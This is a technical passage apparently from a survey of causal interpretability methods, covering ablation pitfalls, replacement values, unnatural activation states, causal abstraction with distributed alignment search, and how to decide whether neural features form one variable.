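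The other problem is that each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had not rolled. The sequence with b ← 1 − a has the same structure. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern that guarantee dependence along the whole chain: the earlier component can bring about every value of the intermediate one, and every path from the earlier component to the outcome passes through the intermediate one. Individual neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because information can travel through many others.

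A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will therefore miss parts of the mechanism. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier analysis had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but not what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on this feature's activation instead of on the model's output. This revealed a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features that detect lists of numbers, to features that detect increasing sequences. It also revealed features for numbered citations, though these may only reflect the texts in the sample.

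#### Remedies and their cost

Mueller recommends interpreting each arrow in a network diagram as a local dependence, and keeping some components that affect other components but not the output. Keeping these components makes diagrams larger and harder to read. More varied test inputs help remove components that matter only in a few texts and distinguish components that have similar effects on a narrow set of inputs.

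For redundant causes, Mueller recommends removing components that are active and activating components that are not. This finds both members of an OR and both members of an AND with two tests per component. It can still fail when ANDs and ORs are combined. If y = (a AND b) OR (c AND d), removing any one component from the intact network doesn't change y, and neither does restoring any one component after all four have been removed. To see an effect in the intact network, the tester has to remove a member of each pair, such as a and c.

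Testing every combination would settle the matter, but even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small allow far too many:

| Heads ablated together | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| Any number | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Testing all pairs is feasible for a model of this size, but it misses a three-way OR, where the output changes only after the tester removes all three components. Greedy search, which Mueller suggests as a compromise, adds the most useful component at each step and so needs far fewer runs. In a pure OR, however, every component has an effect of 0 at the first step, so the effects give no basis for choosing one.

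The method of Gong and colleagues removes the name movers as a group, so it needs about 284 evaluations for 141 candidate heads. The resulting change in a candidate's effect includes its interactions with every subset of the group. But the tester must know the group in advance, and the change does not show which member a backup head replaces.

When a behaviour involves many components, it may be more practical to ablate groups of them that communicate with each other. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads most active in continuing repeated text and, separately, a larger community of heads around them. In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five heads had an effect of only 4.7 and 3.6 percent, respectively, on the paper's measure. From this result alone, a tester could have concluded that the mechanism hardly mattered.

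### Choosing the replacement value

The replacement value affects the interaction as well as the single effects. Suppose a and b both copy an input x, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and y ← 10 − (a − b)². This output is highest when the two agree. On input 3, y is 10, and the effects are:

| Replacement | a alone | b alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
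| Average (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Value from input 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Random input, the same for both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random inputs, separate for each | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Zero is a poor default unless it is the component's normal resting value, as it is for features in a sparse autoencoder (a network that translates activations into a larger set of features, most of which are zero at any time). An activation that varies between 9 and 11 never comes near zero. If it is 11 on one input and 9 on the opposite input, zero is ten times as far from the midpoint of 10 as 9 is, so Ahmad and colleagues would describe setting it to zero on the first input as a dose of −10. In their experiments, the straight-line relationship broke down at doses beyond −1.

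Replacing activations with their average may produce values that no input produces. Mueller mentions two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, which is not on the circle. The replacement also changes the activations more for some inputs than for others, because they start at different distances from the average.

Each resampled value is one that its component takes naturally, though a combination of them may not occur naturally. When a tester resamples several components, drawing all the values from one source input preserves the relationship between them and shows what happens when the group carries information about a different input. Drawing each value from a separate input breaks that relationship, which is necessary for measuring what each component contributes when the others vary independently. In the example, the joint effect is 0 with a shared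 source and 2 with separate sources, and both results are correct because the two methods measure different effects. To measure an interaction, the tester should draw the replacement values once per input and reuse them in all four runs, because fresh draws would add noise.

In an interchange intervention, the tester also chooses how much the source input differs from the base input. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a component interacts little with the rest of the network if the two inputs produce similar activations, or if the later layers respond almost linearly between them. On a grammar task where only one word changed from singular to plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.15.

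A closer pair of inputs can be worse. If the tester only swaps the two names, both prompts still contain a repetition, so the heads that detect repetition seem less important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of corruption and output measure affected which heads they detected in GPT-2 small. They detected head 9 in layer 9 when they swapped names and measured logit differences, but not when they added random noise to the input and measured probabilities.

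Zeroing activations at the wrong step is a programming error that can matter even more than these choices. An attention layer multiplies the outputs of its heads by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing one head's slice before this step removes that head, but zeroing a slice of the same size afterward removes part of every head's output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the two across 144 heads and found a correlation of only 0.057 between the measured effects.

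### Activation states that never occur naturally

Replacing an activation with a naturally occurring value can still produce a combination of activations that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual activations always stays within the natural states only if every combination of naturally occurring values is natural. Correlated activations can meet this condition, as long as every combination occurs at least occasionally. The condition fails, for example, when the natural states form a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is not on the circle.

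Grant and colleagues then checked whether common methods leave the natural range in practice. They tested three:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four word positions;
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, in the same model, with 2,000 activation vectors;
- interchange interventions on learned subspaces, with 1,000 vectors.

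For each method, they measured how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of natural activations. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This shows that the altered activations are unusual, but it doesn't show that conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

#### When unnatural states are harmless

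An unnatural state is harmless if the later computation does not depend on what is unnatural about it. In the earlier network with y ← h + k, swapping only the difference between h and k created a pair that no input produces but left the output unchanged. This supports the claim that the difference does not matter to y, but it does not show how the network normally uses h alone.

Grant and colleagues give another case, in which later layers respond only to the sign of an activation. Replacing 5 with 2 may create a combination of activations that the network doesn't normally produce, but it doesn't change any later result. Testers sometimes want an unnatural state, for instance to check that the network ignores a direction.

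#### When they invalidate a conclusion

An unnatural state can activate a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units whose sum is a score, where a positive score means class A. Two of the units each respond to one of the two natural examples of class A, and the third responds to no natural example. They then add the average difference between the classes to an example of class B. The score rises from 0 to 0.5, but the entire increase comes from the third unit. The intervention therefore makes the network answer "A" without using the units that normally recognise A.

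The altered state can also behave differently in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues add a context variable to the network, it assigns the altered example to class A while this variable is below 0.75 and to class C above that. Natural examples switch to class C only when the variable exceeds 1. A tester who tried only values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Whether an unnatural state matters therefore depends on the claim:

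| Claim | Effect of an unnatural state |
|---|---|
| Overwriting this activation changes the output on these prompts | None, because the claim is about the intervention itself |
| The later layers ignore this direction | None, if the output stays the same in all relevant contexts |
| The network normally produces the answer through this component | Invalidates the claim if the effect passes through units that are silent on natural inputs |
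| This component would have the same effect on new prompts | Makes the claim unreliable unless the tester tries other contexts |

Joshi and colleagues add that a change in behaviour after ablating a circuit does not prove that the behaviour has a unique location in the network.

To check a claim about normal operation, the tester can compare the units active after the intervention with those active on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues also suggest moving the altered activations to the nearest point between natural examples of the intended class and checking whether the effect remains. In their small network the effect disappears, but the nearest point is halfway between the two examples of class A, and the network does not classify that point as A either. Points between natural states can also be unnatural, so losing the effect there is weak evidence that the original result was an artefact.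 Where possible, it is better to replace the altered state with an actual activation from an input that has the intended properties.

Grant and colleagues also trained the subspace search to keep altered activations close to natural ones. On artificial data, this reduced the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still produced the intended output more than 99 percent of the time. Across 30 runs, subspaces with larger distances worked less well on classes left out of training, and distance explained 73 percent of the variation in how well they worked. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on closeness also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that keeping activations closer to natural ones lowers the risk of activating silent units but does not remove it.

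## Deciding which hidden features form one variable

Suppose a tester finds two related directions in a network's activations, for example two that both vary with the day of the week. The tester can treat them as two variables or as one set variable with two components. The tester can decide by looking at how the directions vary across inputs or by intervening on them, but the two methods can give different answers.

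### A statistical criterion

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if someone can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
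- **Mixture:** on some of the inputs b is always zero and only a varies, and these cases do not overlap with the rest. An example is a feature for dog breeds with one coordinate per breed, only one of which is non-zero at a time.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible, and Engels and colleagues regard it as truly multi-dimensional.

The definition allows rotation, so a feature is irreducible only if its components remain dependent under every choice of axes. Correlation alone does not make a pair irreducible. The two temperatures in the bicycle example have a correlation of 0.8, but their sum and difference are independent, so the pair is separable. Any features that jointly follow a normal distribution are also separable.

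Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another, and is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that any single projection of the feature maps close to zero. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

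### The circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. They expected an autoencoder to represent a circle with many similar features, because training penalises it for using just two that are both active most of the time. They therefore grouped similar autoencoder features, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time and scored each reconstruction. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each of these three groups, the values lie in order around a circle.

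An idealised version shows why such a circle is irreducible. Suppose the seven days are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle. Identifying a day takes 2.81 bits of information. The two coordinates share at least 1.95 bits, whichever axes are chosen, so they are far from independent. The circle is not a mixture either, since no straight line passes through more than two of the seven points.

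Irreducibility does not show that the network uses the feature. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered 8 correctly, about as many as random guessing would. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29.

They then intervened on the circle in Mistral and Llama. They trained a linear map from the activations at the weekday's position in the prompt to points on a circle, moved the point to a different day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position in the prompt. Because averaging the rest of the activation prevented other copies of the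 day from interfering, the experiment shows that the circle is enough to convey the day, but not that the models use nothing else.

The circle that the autoencoder found without labels worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point on this circle changed the average difference between the original answer's score and the new answer's score to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained map.

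Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle in one layer of Mistral, and found that the answer depended on the angle. This is a good reason to treat the two coordinates as one variable. If Monday is at angle 0, with coordinates (1, 0), then Wednesday is two steps further round, at (−0.22, 0.97). Giving Monday the first coordinate of Wednesday produces (−0.22, 0), which is close to neither day and lies in the direction halfway between Thursday and Friday.

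### When the statistics mislead

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. It describes how a feature varies over a chosen set of inputs, so the same feature can be reducible on one dataset and irreducible on another. It also leaves out what later layers do with the feature.

A network's output might depend on only the first coordinate of an irreducible circle. Conversely, in the earlier network with y ← h + k, the output depends only on the sum, but the statistical criterion would split h and k into two features if they were independent.

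### Mapping activations to a simpler model

The theory of causal abstraction provides a criterion based on interventions. The tester proposes a simple causal model of the task and assigns a group of activations to each of its variables, possibly leaving some activations unassigned. For each group, a function translates the activations' values into a value of the variable. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening, which is the consistency condition of Rubenstein and colleagues.

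*Causal Abstraction* shows that every such mapping combines three operations: leaving out the unassigned activations, merging each group into a set variable, and merging values that the simple model treats as the same. The values merged in the third operation may have different effects, as with total cholesterol.

One of its examples is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The simple model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second pair matches, and an output that compares them. The paper constructs a small network in which one group of four hidden units encodes the difference between the shapes in the first pair, and another group of four does the same for the second pair.

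One test of the mapping starts with the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The answer is false because the first pair matches and the second does not. An interchange intervention then replaces the second group's activations with those from a source input whose second pair is (triangle, triangle). In the simple model, both pairs now match, so the answer becomes true. The network's answer also becomes true, and the network agrees with the simple model on every other interchange intervention.

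Trained networks rarely agree so completely, so testers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions after which the two outputs match.

### A worked example

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network computes whether two inputs, x1 and x2, are both 1. Its equations are

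- h1 ← 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 ← 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
- output ← h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "true".

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose a tester proposes that h1 represents x1 and h2 represents x2. With base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 1), the tester replaces h1 with 0.60. In the simple model, x1 changes to 1 and the answer becomes true. The network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false, so the two answers differ.

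There are 16 combinations of base and source, and the tester can swap either unit, which makes 32 interventions. The network's output matches the simple model's in 30 of them, so the accuracy is 94 percent. But swaps with no effect on the network would still match the simple model in 24 of the 32 cases, or 75 percent, so a tester should report this baseline next to the accuracy.

The proposed axes were wrong. The combinations 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2 and −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2 equal x1 and x2. If the tester swaps these combinations instead of single units, all 32 outputs match. The two hidden units together represent x1 and x2, although neither unit represents either variable by itself.

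### Distributed alignment search

When nobody knows the right axes, the simple model can guide the search for them. Geiger and colleagues introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search:

1. Choose a simple model, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Carry out a distributed interchange intervention, swapping the rotated dimensions assigned to one variable.
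4. Compare the output with that of the simple model after the matching intervention.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. After many repetitions, measure interchange intervention accuracy on inputs that the search did not use.

The dimensions assigned to a variable span a subspace of the activations, so a variable can have several dimensions and a neuron can contribute to several variables.

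Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality and found a rotation with 100 percent accuracy. They also got 100 percent for a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the two sentences differed in one word. The simple model for this task had one variable for the relation between the two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal", but the subspace for this relation could be divided into a representation of each word. The equality network's subspace for "the first pair matches" could not be divided into representations of the two objects.

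A model with one variable can therefore have perfect accuracy even if the subspace contains two, so the tester should also test a model that has them as separate variables.

### The objection from flexible maps

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, which are linear. The theory of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, provided they are reversible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, so a perfect fit is then no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

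The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations contain all the information in the input. A flexible map can therefore compute any of the algorithm's variables from the activations and give each variable its own coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the result back into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map does the computation that the tester hoped to find in the network.

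Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the name task, with a simple model whose one variable recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps gave perfect accuracy on untrained, randomly initialised language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

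One reply is that a map should also work on new cases. The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe that map as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. On the name task, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model, so these maps too may learn part of the task. *Causal Abstraction* argues against building linearity into the theory, because some networks may represent variables non-linearly. It treats each choice of units as a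 hypothesis to test. Allowing only linear maps still permits multi-dimensional features. For example, a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the weekday circle, although the angle within that plane is a non-linear function of the activations.

A tester who doesn't know the right map has reason to use controls. The tester can run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network, and can test the map on words that were not used to find it. If the random copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of what training produced. A tester who uses non-linear maps should also report how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

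### Features that do not interact but are not selective

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that look separate can also be controlled separately. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar and labelled each for four concepts:

- voice: active or passive;
- tense: present or past;
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative;
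- domain: news, science, fantasy or other.

An example of an active, present-tense, positive science sentence is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Mueller and colleagues could set the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment anywhere from 0 to 1 by including some combinations of these attributes more often. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models' weights.

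They first looked for each concept in the activations using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, and several kinds of sparse autoencoder, which are trained without labels. They scored each method by how strongly a concept correlated with the best-matching probe or autoencoder feature on test sentences without the artificial correlation. Probes scored highest at training correlations below 0.9, but their scores were stable only up to 0.5 and then declined.

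Most autoencoder features were related to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier typically needed about ten features to recover a concept as well as it could. Given these results, one would expect changing a feature to affect one concept, though perhaps weakly.

#### Steering one feature

To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the autoencoder feature that correlated most with each concept value, such as "positive", and set it to five times its highest normal activation. This is called steering. They then used probes on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed, and calculated two scores:

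- selectivity: a feature's effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts;
- independence: the effect on a concept value of its own feature, divided by the sum of the effects on it of the features for other concepts.

Effects count as positive, whatever their direction. The table gives average scores for three kinds of autoencoder. The shift autoencoder learns from differences between the activations of two sentences.

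| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

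A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. For a sentiment feature, that sum covers at most eight values of the other concepts, so the average side effect is at least half as large as the intended one. Some individual features had much higher selectivity, up to 1.29. Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered six of the twelve averages and raised the other six, so correlation in the autoencoder's training data does not seem to be the main cause of the side effects.

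Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest normal activation, and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the features hardly interacted according to the interaction formula for two components.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose steering feature f raises the log-odds of "science" by 1 and of "positive" by 0.5, and steering feature g does the reverse. Steering both raises each by 1.5, the sum of the separate effects, even though each feature affects both concepts. Additivity also suggests a way to change one concept alone. Steering f at full strength and g at minus half strength would raise "science" by 0.75 and leave "positive" unchanged. However, Mueller and colleagues tested only positive strengths, so a tester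 would have to check that the effects still add up when one strength is negative.

#### How far the result goes

The side effects do not seem to come from the probes, which were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others. Choosing features by their estimated influence on the output, instead of by correlation, made the effects larger and slightly less selective.

But the selectivity scores were measured with features set to five times their normal maximum, and side effects might be smaller within the normal range. The test also changed one feature at a time, although each concept was spread over about ten. Poor selectivity therefore shows that a single feature is a poor way to control its concept, but not that two concepts form one variable, since a better combination of features might still separate them. Finally, the sentences were artificial and the four concepts simple,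 so the results are weak evidence of how often steering has side effects in ordinary use.

### Concepts that always vary together

When the training correlation is 1, the science domain and positive sentiment always occur together. No analysis of such data can tell the two concepts apart, as Joshi and colleagues explain. They call hypotheses equivalent if the available evidence cannot distinguish them. The evidence can at best identify a class of equivalent hypotheses, without showing which of them is right.

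Suppose a sentence's activation is s·u + t·v, where s is 1 for positive sentences and 0 otherwise, t is 1 for science sentences and 0 otherwise, and u and v are the directions that represent these features. If s and t are always equal, every activation is either 0 or u + v. The data then determine u + v but not u and v separately, because any two directions with the same sum fit equally well. More sentences of the same kind would not help, just as more plots did not help when fertiliser and water always had the same level. Adding one positive sentence that is not about science would identify both directions, because its activation is u, and subtracting u from u + v gives v.

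Real activations contain noise, so a few such sentences may not be enough. As in the fertiliser experiment, a correlation of 0.9 makes the variance of each separate estimate about five times what it would be with no correlation.

In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, the shift autoencoder's average score stayed level even at a training correlation of 1, which appears to conflict with this. They note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, so any separation must come from assumptions built into the method. Their sample texts also suggest that the concepts became mixed. When they steered the "science" feature after the prompt "Once upon a time", Gemma wrote about a girl with a genetic disorder using an autoencoder trained without the correlation, and about a brave girl with a heart condition using one trained with complete correlation.

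Intervening on the activations solves only part of the problem. A tester can add any direction to an activation, including one that never occurs alone, and observe what the network does. But without an input that has one concept and lacks the other, the tester cannot tell which concept the direction represents in the input. If people labelled the network's outputs after each intervention, their labels would show which concept the direction affects in the outputs. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

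### A procedure for deciding

For two features that may represent different concepts:

1. Check whether the data contain each concept without the other. If they do not, report one set variable and name it after both concepts. This is enough for predictions about cases in which the two still occur together.
2. Choose the axes before counting the variables. Single neurons or autoencoder features may each mix two variables that other directions separate. Use distributed alignment search to compare a simple model that has one variable with a model that has two, and include the controls for flexible maps.
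3. Change one feature at a time, using activations from real inputs that differ in only one concept. Measure both concepts in the output, on inputs not used in the search.
4. Keep the features separate if each changes its own concept and its side effect stays below a limit chosen in advance. If one feature comes earlier in the network and changes the other, keep them separate as cause and effect.
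5. If the side effects remain whatever axes the tester tries, report the features as one set, together with the effect of each on both concepts.

Whether features interact does not determine whether they form one variable. In the network that computes whether x1 and x2 are both 1, the two variables interact, but a tester can still set each one separately to a meaningful value. The features in Mueller and colleagues' work hardly interacted but still had side effects.

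The most useful additional data are the missing combinations. For science and positive sentiment, these are negative sentences about science and positive sentences about other subjects, ideally in pairs that differ in only one concept. A tester can write them if they are rare in existing text. For the two coordinates of the weekday circle, the missing combinations cannot exist, because no day has the first coordinate of Wednesday and the second coordinate of Monday.
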